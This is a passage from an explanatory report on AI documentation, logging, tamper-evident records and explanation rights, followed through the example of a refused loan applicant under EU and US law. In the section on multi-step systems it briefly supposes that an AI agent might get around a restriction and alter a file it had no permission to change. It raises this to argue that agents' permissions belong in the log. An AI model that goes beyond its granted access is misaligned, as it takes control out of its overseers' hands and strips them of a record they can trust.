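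### Do developers fill them in, and does anyone read them?

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of model cards. It covers 74,970 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as of October 2022. Of these, 32,111, or about 43 percent, had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5 percent of all downloads. Liang and colleagues used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

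| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers described what they had done but mostly left out how well the system worked and where it failed, which is what a deployer most needs to know. The test results they did report tended to be averages over a whole test set, which can hide errors about particular groups. A section's presence also doesn't show that anybody thought about it, since software generated 542 of the 639 environmental sections from a template.

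A smaller study, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), found better coverage of basic information. Of the 100 Hugging Face cards it examined, more than 90 percent covered the model's architecture, computing needs and evaluation measures. Only about 20 percent covered interpretability, meaning how a person might understand the model's outputs. The two studies chose and scored their cards differently, so the contrast with 2022 is weak evidence that developers have improved.

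Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding model cards increases downloads. One of them wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes over each. The team compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. In the first batch, of 26 models, weekly downloads rose by 2.2 percent, no more than the comparison group's 2.4 percent. In the second, of 16 models, they rose by 29 percent, with no significant change in the comparison group. Thanksgiving may have lowered the first figure, but the overall evidence that the cards increased downloads is weak.

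Downloads are also a poor measure of whether a card helps people choose a suitable model. A good card can reduce downloads, because people who learn from it that the model is wrong for their purpose will not download it. To learn whether cards improve decisions, researchers would need to observe people choosing models with and without cards, and compare how often each group picks an unsuitable one.

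Companies that build the most widely used models disclose fairly little about them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies on 100 items of information and found an average score of 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use their models and what effects this has. They often published test results but gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed whether test material had also been in the training data, which is a serious omission because a model can do well on a test if it has already seen the answers.

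The average was 58 in 2024, but growing secrecy may not explain the whole fall. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) page explains that the 2025 edition changed the items and made several harder to satisfy. Companies did cooperate less. Of those the team approached, 30 percent agreed to submit a report, compared with 74 percent the year before. Some also stopped disclosing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

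A high score on the index shows that the public can find the information, but not that a deployer read it before building on the model. A low-scoring company might still give a large customer the details under contract. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model would use its card to seek a remedy, but none of these three studies looked for a case where someone had done so.

### New York City's hiring law

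Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use automated tools to screen candidates in the city to have an independent bias audit no more than a year old and to publish a summary of the results. They must also tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares the rates at which the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, much as US regulators do when they apply the 80 percent rule of thumb. The law doesn't set a pass mark, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

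For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does so. An employer with no audit online therefore hasn't necessarily broken the law. It may have no such tool, or it may have decided that its tool doesn't count. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which. An employer whose audit turned out badly also has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered.

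In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforces the law. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters never reached the right department. Candidates who had received no notice also had little reason to suspect that a tool had scored them, so few were likely to complain.

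## What should be recorded each time the system is used?

System documentation describes how a credit model generally behaves, but not what it did with one application. If our applicant appeals a year after her refusal, the developer may have updated the model twice and the loan officer may have left. The lender then has to rely on its log, so the log needs to contain more than scores.

### One applicant's log entry

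Here is an entry for our applicant, with invented details, that would let an investigator reconstruct both the score and the refusal.

| What to record | Her entry | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2026, 10:42 | Which rules applied that day |
| Input | Income €2,900 a month, debt payments €1,300 a month, two missed payments | Whether the facts were right |
| Model version | 4.2 | Whether another version would score her differently |
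| Settings | Cutoff of 600 | Whether this was the lender's approved cutoff |
| Retrieved documents | Credit report of 2 March, with a copy | Where a wrong fact came from |
| Output | Score of 580 | What the loan officer saw |
| Reviewer's action | Officer 17 opened the file at 11:05 and accepted the score at 11:09 | Whether anyone looked, and for how long |
| Final decision | Refusal, by letter of 4 March | Whether the decision followed from the review |

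Suppose the developer releases version 4.3 in May, and it gives the same applicant 604 points, which is above the cutoff. If the lender hadn't recorded which version it used in March, it couldn't tell from rerunning her application whether the March score had been a mistake. The lender also needs a copy of the credit report rather than a link, because the link would lead to the corrected report if the credit bureau later changed it. The time the officer spent on the file is useful because four seconds would be good evidence of a careless review, although four minutes wouldn't prove that the review was careful.

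Two draft standards from CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, cover log entries. One, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), is the European edition of the draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970. Its typical entry includes the time, source, event type, content and severity level. A user's override of the system can be one type of event. According to the draft, developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is in use, so a lender should expect to revise its list after the first few complaints.

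The other draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), counts an expected change that fails to happen as an event. Under that definition, the lender's log could record that no officer opened the file. Without that entry, a blank in the reviewer's row could mean either that nobody reviewed the score or that the software failed to record the review.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

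The credit model does arithmetic on a few facts, so the same version with the same input should produce 580 every time. Language models are less repeatable because they assign a probability to each possible next word, or part of a word, and the software around them picks one, usually with some randomness. If the lender uses a language model to summarise files for its loan officers, a rerun may mention a debt that the original summary left out.

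Engineers can remove the deliberate randomness by always taking the most probable word. Answers may still vary, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits might have to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds up to 101. Companies that run language models process customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can decide which one is chosen, and every later word depends on that choice.

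Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave a model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable word, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 words or parts of words. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. After the team rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the sums, all 1,000 answers were the same.

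Exact replay is therefore possible, but a lender that rents a language model can't rewrite its supplier's software. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, also identifies these batch effects, rather than control over the random numbers, as what limits replay. The supplier may also have withdrawn the model by the time anyone asks. The safe course is for the log to hold the text that the loan officer actually saw. (If the model also wrote out reasons, the log can keep those too, though whether they are true is a separate question.)

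Rerunning the model can still show how often it leaves out the debt. If 99 of 100 new summaries mention the debt, the original omission was a rare failure. If only half do, the lender should not be using the model for this job.

### Systems that take several steps

An AI agent carries out a task in steps and chooses many of them itself. A lender's agent might fetch a credit report, use a second model to estimate the applicant's income, and then update her file. The final result alone would leave out most of what an investigator needs, so the log should also include each tool call (a request the agent makes to other software), the reply, and anything the agent read from or wrote to its memory.

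The record should also include the agent's permissions at the time. If the agent changed a file it should have left alone, either it got around a restriction or someone had given it too much access. An engineer has to fix the first problem, and a manager may have to answer for the second. The instructions that one component passes to another should be recorded too, because they can also show where a fault lies. Suppose the agent asked the second model to estimate annual income from the last three months, and the applicant does seasonal work. If the second model did exactly what the agent asked, the fault lies in the instruction.

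Even a complete list of steps may not show which step caused the result. Mahale illustrates this with an invented chain of four steps. The second step retrieves a 1 or a 0 with equal chance. The fourth copies that number nine times in ten and otherwise gives the other number. The result is the average of these two numbers, and the first and third steps don't affect it. In the run under investigation, both numbers were 1, so the result was 1. An investigator can test a step by redoing it many times and measuring how far the average result moves.

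| Step redone | Change if later steps use new random numbers | Change if later steps reuse the recorded ones |
|---|---|---|
| First (no effect) | −0.50 | 0 |
| Second (retrieval) | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Third (no effect) | −0.05 | 0 |
| Fourth (acts on the retrieval) | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Redoing the first step with new random numbers also redoes the retrieval, so a step that does nothing looks as important as the one that matters most. Reusing the recorded random numbers prevents this, which is why Mahale wants agents' logs to include them.

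The method still fails in about one run in ten, when the fourth step does the opposite of the retrieval. In those runs, changing the retrieval moves the fourth step the other way, so the two changes cancel out and the retrieval appears to have had no effect. Mahale worked this out for an invented chain, not a working system, and knew of no monitoring tool that records enough to separate a step's own effect from its effect on later steps. An investigator with a good log can establish what an agent did at each step, but should be more suspicious of claims about which step was to blame.

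### How to make tampering detectable

The lender itself keeps the log that might embarrass it. Suppose the lender refused someone who scored 610, above the cutoff, and an employee later changed the recorded score to 580 to hide the mistake. A hash chain can expose such a change.

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and a good method makes it impractical to find different data with the same hash. In a chain, each hash is calculated from the new record and the previous hash. A toy version adds the score to seven times the previous hash and keeps the last two digits of the total, starting from a previous hash of zero.

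| Record | Original score | Original hash | Score after tampering | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 40 | 640 | 40 |
| 2 | 610 | 90 | 580 | 60 |
| 3 | 620 | 50 | 620 | 40 |

The original hash of the second record is 90, because 610 plus seven times 40 is 890. Changing the score alters that hash and also the hash of the third record, which nobody touched. An auditor who recalculates the chain will find that it no longer matches the stored hashes. The same check shows if someone has removed a record from the middle, inserted one or moved one. Two digits allow only 100 different hashes, so a forger could easily find a match by trial and error. SHA-256, a widely used method, allows about 10<sup>77</sup>.

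*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) describes a system for decisions such as appeals against health insurers. As it works, the system records the output of each step and each decision to send a case to a person in a SHA-256 hash chain. Seck argues that a record pieced together afterwards is evidence of what a system did but not of its reasoning. Seck tested whether the system decided 11 insurance appeals correctly and sent doubtful cases to a person, but not whether the record helped anyone investigate a mistake.

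A chain that only the lender holds offers little protection. The employee who changed 610 to 580 could also replace all the later hashes, leaving a consistent chain of 40, 60 and 40. Only someone who held the original final hash of 50 could detect the change. The lender must therefore regularly send its latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor or a regulator, who learns nothing about the applicants from it. If the lender does this every midnight, it can still alter the day's records until then. The outsider can also use the hash to detect whether the lender has cut records off the end of its log, since the shortened chain would otherwise look complete.

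A hash cannot show that a record was true or that the lender recorded everything. If a clerk types in the wrong income or the officer clicks "accept" without reading, the chain preserves that entry unchanged. An application that never entered the log leaves no gap in the chain, so an auditor needs an independent source to find missing records. For example, if the lender posted 212 refusal letters in March and its log has 209 refusals, three refusals are missing from the log.

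### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires developers to ensure that high-risk systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German engineering association VDE, these logs must help to identify risks and significant changes to the system, let the developer monitor it after sale, and let the deployer monitor it in use.

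Article 12 gives a detailed list of minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for credit scoring, and it does not expressly require a lender's log to include what the loan officer did, although the officer's action may be the main issue in an appeal.

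Article 19 requires developers to keep these automatic logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Banks keep them with the records that financial services law already requires. For lending, all these duties begin in December 2027. Mahale points out that the Act's right to an explanation has applied since August 2026, so people can already ask for reasons that nobody yet has to log.

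Each company has to keep only the logs it controls. If the lender uses the credit model through the developer's website, the developer may hold the record of the score while the lender holds the record of the officer's review. The lender's contract with the developer should say how the lender can get the record of the score, and for how long.

Six months is also short for a dispute. Moffatt used Air Canada's chatbot in November 2022 and got a decision in 2024. An immediate complaint should prompt a company to preserve its records, but some people take longer than six months to suspect that anything went wrong. US lenders generally have to keep the records of a consumer's credit application for 25 months after notifying the applicant. CEN's draft European standard takes a sensible approach to irreversible harms, which is to keep logs until people can identify the harm and trace its cause.

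### The unfinished standards

Standards could fill in what Article 12 leaves open. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. The quality management standard gained that status on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), but no logging standard has it yet.

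ISO/IEC 24970 is the closer of the two logging standards to completion. In June 2026, Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that it had reached the final draft stage. It supplies the technical groundwork, and the European draft, prEN 18229-1, is meant to connect that groundwork to Article 12. The European draft was open for comment from 28 May to 27 July 2026, according to the Serbian standards body (ISS, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). CEN lists its publication date as 30 May 2027, about six months before the duties for lending begin.

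The logging standard might arrive sooner. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary shortcut for AI Act standards, under which a draft that does well in the public enquiry can skip its final vote. If the logging draft takes this route, comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next edition, and companies could spend the first years following a text with known faults.

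The draft's definition of traceability may matter more than its timing. For Article 12, traceability means that the logs are detailed enough to reconstruct how the system was functioning, so that an authority or the developer can verify that it matched the version the developer put on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This definition does not serve the applicant. A log could meet it by showing that version 4.2 was scoring loans as intended, and still be useless to an applicant who wants to know why an officer let her score stand.

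### Police reports without a first draft

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, sells Draft One, a program that uses a language model to draft police reports from body camera audio. The officer edits the draft, fills in the gaps and signs the result. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Draft One did not save the original draft. An Axon product manager had said the company did this on purpose, to avoid creating more "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

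Suppose a signed report quotes a suspect as saying "I hit him", and the recording is unclear. If those words were in the draft, the software may have transcribed the audio wrongly and the officer failed to notice. If the officer added them, the defence lawyer will want to ask what the officer remembers. Without the draft, an officer can't prove that a mistake came from the software, and an officer who made up the quote can blame the software. The police department also can't count how often its officers correct the drafts, which would be a simple way to check whether they read them. Running the audio through the program again doesn't solve this, since it may well produce a different draft.

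These mistakes can be hard to spot. In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police it would not accept reports written with AI, after seeing one that was otherwise excellent but mentioned an officer who was never at the scene.

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 524 (SB 524) has required police agencies that use AI to write a report to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the report. Each page must name the AI program and disclose its use, and the officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that the facts in it are true. The agency must also record who used the AI and which recordings it drew on. Under the law, a draft does not count as the officer's own statement. This addresses a reasonable worry that lawyers would treat the software's errors in saved drafts as the officer's lies.

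The law's list is shorter than the one for our loan applicant. It omits the model's version and settings, so an investigator who finds a pattern of mistakes may be unable to tell whether an update caused it. But it does require keeping the first draft, which nobody can reliably recreate later.

### The people in the logs

Our applicant's entry records her income, debts and missed payments, as well as the timing of an employee's work to the minute. Logs made to hold an organisation to account can therefore be used to monitor its customers and staff.

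Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. They recruited 400 professionals with software experience through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and chose the 100 from those who said they had worked with such systems. The participants came from 21 countries, and most had no more than five years' experience.

| Finding | Share of participants |
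|---|---|
| The organisation records information about its system automatically | 87% |
| It keeps records to monitor or improve the system's performance | 74% |
| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58% |
| It uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| It keeps records to comply with laws or regulations | 31% |
| Employees tried to evade record-keeping or pushed back | 23% |
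| Outsiders had queried or challenged its records | 11% |

Of the 58 participants who reported a change in their organisation, 50 called it positive. Some said colleagues took more care over orders and paperwork. Others said people became depressed or less active, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". In one organisation, employees changed large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. A hash chain with an outside copy could have preserved evidence of both changes if the log recorded edits.

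These figures are weak evidence of how common the harms and recording practices are, because the participants volunteered online and nobody checked what they reported about their workplaces. The survey also covered algorithmic systems in general, not only AI. It is better evidence that the harms occur and that organisations keep records mainly for their own purposes. Only 9 percent of participants said their organisation recorded information about non-users affected by the system's results, who are often the people who would need a record to appeal.

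A lender can't entirely avoid the conflict over staff, because recording how officers review scores means recording officers at work. But it can choose how to use that record. If it ranks officers by the minutes they spend on each file, they will learn to leave files open while they do something else, and the log will become worthless as evidence of care. Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies that restrict the use of such records for watching workers. For instance, the lender could look at an officer's entries only when someone complains or an auditor draws a sample.

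The lender protects applicants mainly by recording no more than an investigation would need and deleting it on time. Removing a record from a hash chain breaks the chain. One solution is to keep the applicant's details in a separate file and put only a hash of that file in the log. The lender can then delete the file without breaking the chain. The file should also contain a long random number, because otherwise someone could hash plausible sets of details until one matched the hash in the log.

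Deleting data can also remove evidence of unfairness. Chappidi and colleagues cite a British police force whose face recognition system deleted the images of people it did not recognise. This protected passers-by but hindered attempts to assess the system's fairness. The minimum records required by the AI Act could leave the same gap, because the only inputs they cover are those that led to a match. Suppose a system wrongly matches 50 people, 30 of them women. If women were 60 percent of the people scanned, the error rate was the same for both sexes, but if they were 30 percent, the rate for women was more than three times the rate for men. A rough count of the women and men who walked past would show which was true without storing anyone's image.

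## What explanation is owed to a person after a decision goes against them?

The lender's log may contain everything an investigator needs, but the applicant has only a letter refusing her a loan. How much more the lender must tell her depends on where she lives. The leading EU case on this question concerned a mobile phone contract.

### A contract for €10 a month

A phone company refused an Austrian woman, called CK in the court papers, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her as not creditworthy enough. The assessment came from a scoring firm now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her meaningful information about how it had scored her.

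The order relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies may still make such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when the person explicitly consents or when a law allows them. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give her side and demand that a human intervene. Article 15 lets people ask for the data a company holds about them and, after such a decision, for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

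Dun & Bradstreet sent CK a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It then went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her anything more. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the firm had not told her enough, but the firm sent nothing more. When CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused, saying the firm had met its obligation.

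CK sued again, this time in Vienna's administrative court. That court noticed that the score Dun & Bradstreet had sent her indicated very good credit, even though the phone company had refused her because of the firm's assessment. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the GDPR required. The Court answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), more than five years after CK had first won. Even then her case was not over, because the Court only interprets EU law and the Vienna court still had to apply it.

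### Neither a formula nor a full description

An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed what CK needed, including the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the firm's account.

The Court of Justice held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". Lawyers had disputed this for years, partly because the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision in its preamble but not in Articles 15 or 22. The company must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, so that they can contest the decision.

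Our lender's model shows why a formula would not be enough. Let D be 1 for an applicant with high debt and 0 for anyone else, and let M be 1 for an applicant who has missed payments and 0 for anyone else. Then:

score = 640 − 20D − 30M − 10DM

For our applicant both are 1, so the score is 640 − 20 − 30 − 10 = 580. The formula describes the model completely, but she would have to work out that the last term penalises the combination, and a real model might have thousands of terms. A detailed description of every step would be no better, because she would have to find the reason for her refusal among pages on how the lender fetched and cleaned her credit report. The Court held that neither kind of explanation is concise and intelligible enough, and that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it.

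The Court suggested instead telling the person how far different data would have changed the result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. Our applicant could be told that she would have cleared the cutoff of 600 with less debt or without the missed payments. From that one sentence, she can learn what to work on and which facts to check.

The Court said only that the Vienna court could find such an explanation sufficient, so companies shouldn't assume that it always will be. Such an explanation would not tell our applicant why the cutoff is 600 or why the lender thinks missed payments matter, and on Vredenburgh's account of self-advocacy she should know both. There may also be several true counterfactuals, and a company can choose the least embarrassing one. The expert's examples of the data behind CK's score were date of birth, address and sex. If either a higher income or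 a different address would have got CK the contract, she would probably much rather know about the address.

### Who sees the trade secrets?

A company may believe that a proper explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data. The Court held that the company must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law doesn't permit such a blanket rule.

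This seems a sensible compromise, because the company no longer judges its own claim to secrecy. It also lets a judge check whether the explanation is true by comparing CK's score with other people's, which CK could not do without seeing their data. The weakness is that somebody has to start a case, and few people would litigate for years over a €10 phone contract.

### When a loan officer makes the final decision

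Article 22 covers decisions that are "solely" automated, but it may still apply to our lender even though a loan officer reviews every score. In a 2023 ruling about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, cited by the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court of Justice held that a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. Our lender runs the model itself, so its case is slightly different, but the same reasoning could apply if its officers accept nearly every score. The lender has a better defence if they often overrule the model, and its log would show how often they do.

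Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person ask the deployer of a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers only decisions based on the system's output, including those made by a human.

The right is narrow in other ways. It covers only the uses listed in one annex of the Act, such as credit scoring, hiring and public benefits, which leaves out AI in products such as medical devices. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. A lender could arguably comply by describing the score's role in the decision without explaining how the model produced it. Article 86 sets no deadline for a reply, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It took effect in August 2026, although a lender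 might argue that no system counts as high-risk until the Act's postponed rules begin in December 2027.

Borrowers have a more specific right under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026. The lender must tell them promptly if it rejects their application. If automated processing played a part in assessing their creditworthiness, they can also get a clear explanation of the assessment, give their view and have the lender review the decision. This is probably our applicant's best route, since she wouldn't need to show how far the officer relied on the score.

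### The reasons American lenders must give

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, the notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the credit bureau and tell her that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes in it.

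These duties apply whether a person or a program made the decision, which avoids the European argument over "solely". But the reasons can be very brief. The official commentary on Regulation B doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, and it says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Our applicant might read only "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "delinquent past or present credit obligations". Both are true, but she could easily conclude that she has to fix both before she reapplies, when fixing either would be enough.

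In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees these rules, advised that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons and can't excuse themselves by saying a model is too opaque. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but the lenders' duty comes from the Act itself, which requires specific reasons and has no exception for complicated models. Applicants can sue lenders who ignore this requirement.

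### Colorado's new notice

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers lending, housing, jobs, education, insurance, health care and essential public services, with exemptions for many insurers and health providers. It replaced a 2024 law that never took effect. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it drops the earlier law's impact assessments and duty of reasonable care, and focuses on telling people about decisions that went against them.

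The Act applies when a system "materially influences" a decision, so a loan officer's involvement doesn't exempt the lender. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain the person's rights and give them a simple way to request more information, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of the data it used.

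She can then have wrong facts corrected, such as two missed payments wrongly listed on her credit report, but she can't demand that the lender change a score or prediction, such as raising 580 to 620. For that, she has to ask for a review, which the deployer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, must look at the available primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. This standard is demanding, but it is hard to predict how often companies will say that meeting it would be commercially unreasonable.

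Deployers must keep records of their compliance for at least three years, while the AI Act's minimum for logs is six months. Under the Act, these records "may include" version identifiers and lists of changes. It does not expressly mention the applicant's score or what the loan officer did with it, so a lender might keep three years of records that do little to help her appeal.

The Act doesn't expressly require the notice to say why the decision went against the person. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft published in August, would require deployers to give the principal reasons, disclose any score they relied on and identify the data behind it. One of the draft's examples is a tenant whose security deposit doubled because a program rated her risk of damaging the property at 82 out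 of 100. The landlord would have to tell her that number and say that it came from her rental history and credit score.

The state issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended after Elon Musk's xAI sued in April over the 2024 law. The lawsuit doesn't seem to have stopped the new Act. In its letter accompanying the October draft, the state promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which suggests that it intends to enforce the Act.

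The attorney general may not enforce the Act very often. Only he can bring a case under it, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to correct a fixable violation. For the 2026–27 financial year, the legislature gave his department $46,190 for this work, assuming it would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

### California's higher bar

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day, but they cover fewer decisions. They apply only when a system substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A company is outside the rules if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Unlike Colorado's Act, the rules also exempt businesses below certain sizes.

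Where California's rules do apply, they offer more. The company must tell people before it uses the system and describe how the system works. Afterwards, people can ask how the system processed their information, what it produced and how the company used the result. The company must generally let them either opt out in advance or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

Our applicant probably wouldn't benefit from the new rules. If her loan officer reviews scores properly, the rules don't cover the decision. California's privacy law also exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which includes much of what lenders collect from applicants. The rules are likely to matter more when a program rejects someone for a job or a flat.

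### The notice she should receive

The lender could send her this notice if it refused her in March 2027. Her debt payments take up 45 percent of her income, and we assume the model treats anything above 40 percent as high debt. No single applicant would be covered by all these laws, but comparing them shows what each one adds. "Draft" means Colorado's August draft, except where the table says October.

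| Sentence in the notice | EU law | US federal law | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| We refused your loan application on 4 March 2027. | Consumer Credit Directive | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Act |
| A program gave you a credit score of 580, and we normally refuse applicants below 600. | GDPR; AI Act for the program's role | Fair Credit Reporting Act, for some scores | Act for the program's role; draft for the score |
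| A loan officer checked the score and could have overruled it. | AI Act, arguably | None | Draft |
| The main reasons were that your debt payments take up 45 percent of your income and that you missed two payments. | GDPR; AI Act | Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but not the figures | Draft |
| You would have scored above 600 with debt payments below 40 percent of your income, or with no missed payments. | GDPR, as one way to comply | None | None |
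| The missed payments appear in a report from this credit bureau, which will send you a free copy and correct mistakes. | GDPR, for the source | Fair Credit Reporting Act | Act, on request; October draft for the bureau's name |
| You can ask us for the program's name, version and developer, and for the sources of the data it used. | None for the program's details | None | Act |
| You can correct wrong facts and ask for a review by someone who can change the decision. | GDPR; Consumer Credit Directive | Fair Credit Reporting Act, for the credit report only | Act |
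| Federal law forbids lenders to discriminate, and this agency enforces it. | None | Regulation B | None |

The GDPR entries apply if the score effectively decided the matter. In the EU, she would have to ask for most of the explanation, while American lenders often send their reasons automatically.

The fifth sentence is the most useful one for her next application, and none of these American laws requires it. The lender could produce it easily, because software can change one fact at a time and rerun the model. It would reveal only that she would have scored above 600, not that she would have scored 620 or 610.

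### Is this too much to ask of businesses?

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, thinks Colorado's October draft goes too far. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), it objected that the draft makes deployers name every source of a person's data, including data brokers, schools and employers. The draft also presumes that deployers know where their suppliers got the data. The Chamber wants deployers to report only categories, such as "public records". It also asked for at least a year to comply after the state publishes the final rules.

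EPIC, a US privacy group, argued almost the opposite at the same hearing. It called the draft a positive step but warned that many of its provisions would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. The Act itself has some large gaps. For example, it doesn't cover tools that people use solely to summarise information for human review. If a language model leaves a pay rise out of its summary of our applicant's file, the lender could refuse her the loan as a result and might not have to tell her that a program was involved.

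Both sides have a point about sources. If the source is given only as "public records", our applicant won't know where to send a correction, but tracing a fact back through four data brokers could cost more than it is worth. As a fallback, the Chamber proposes naming whoever supplied the data directly to the deployer. This seems reasonable as long as that supplier must also say where it got the data. Federal law already requires lenders to name the credit bureau, so much of this is familiar to them.

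The Chamber's objection about influence is less convincing. The October draft presumes that a system materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker looked at its output and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw objects that this penalises accuracy, because the presumption also applies when a careful officer agrees with the score on independent grounds. But the lender can rebut it by showing that the officer independently reviewed substantial information. It makes sense to ask the lender for this proof because the lender, unlike the applicant, has the log.

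The Chamber also opposes disclosing scores to people who request their data, because outsiders might use the scores to work out how a model operates. One applicant's score of 580 reveals very little, but someone who collected thousands of scores and the data behind them could learn much more. The risk is therefore real for fraud detection, where criminals have good reason to try. The Act already exempts companies from disclosing information that would compromise fraud prevention programs required by law.

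Colorado's Act will require lenders to tell applicants about the system's role and their new rights, but lenders can do this in the notice they already send under federal law. AFSA (2026), an association of consumer lenders, complained that the Act duplicates federal law, but the added burden on lenders is modest. It is larger for a landlord who has never had to write such a letter.

### When the supplier holds the evidence

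The lender can't explain a score it doesn't understand, and the developer may be unwilling to help. Each law deals with this problem differently.

In CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the credit score because it had produced the score and had the evidence. This works well when an outside firm's score effectively decides the matter, but the firm can explain only the score. Dun & Bradstreet may not have known why the phone company demanded a particular level of creditworthiness for a €10 contract.

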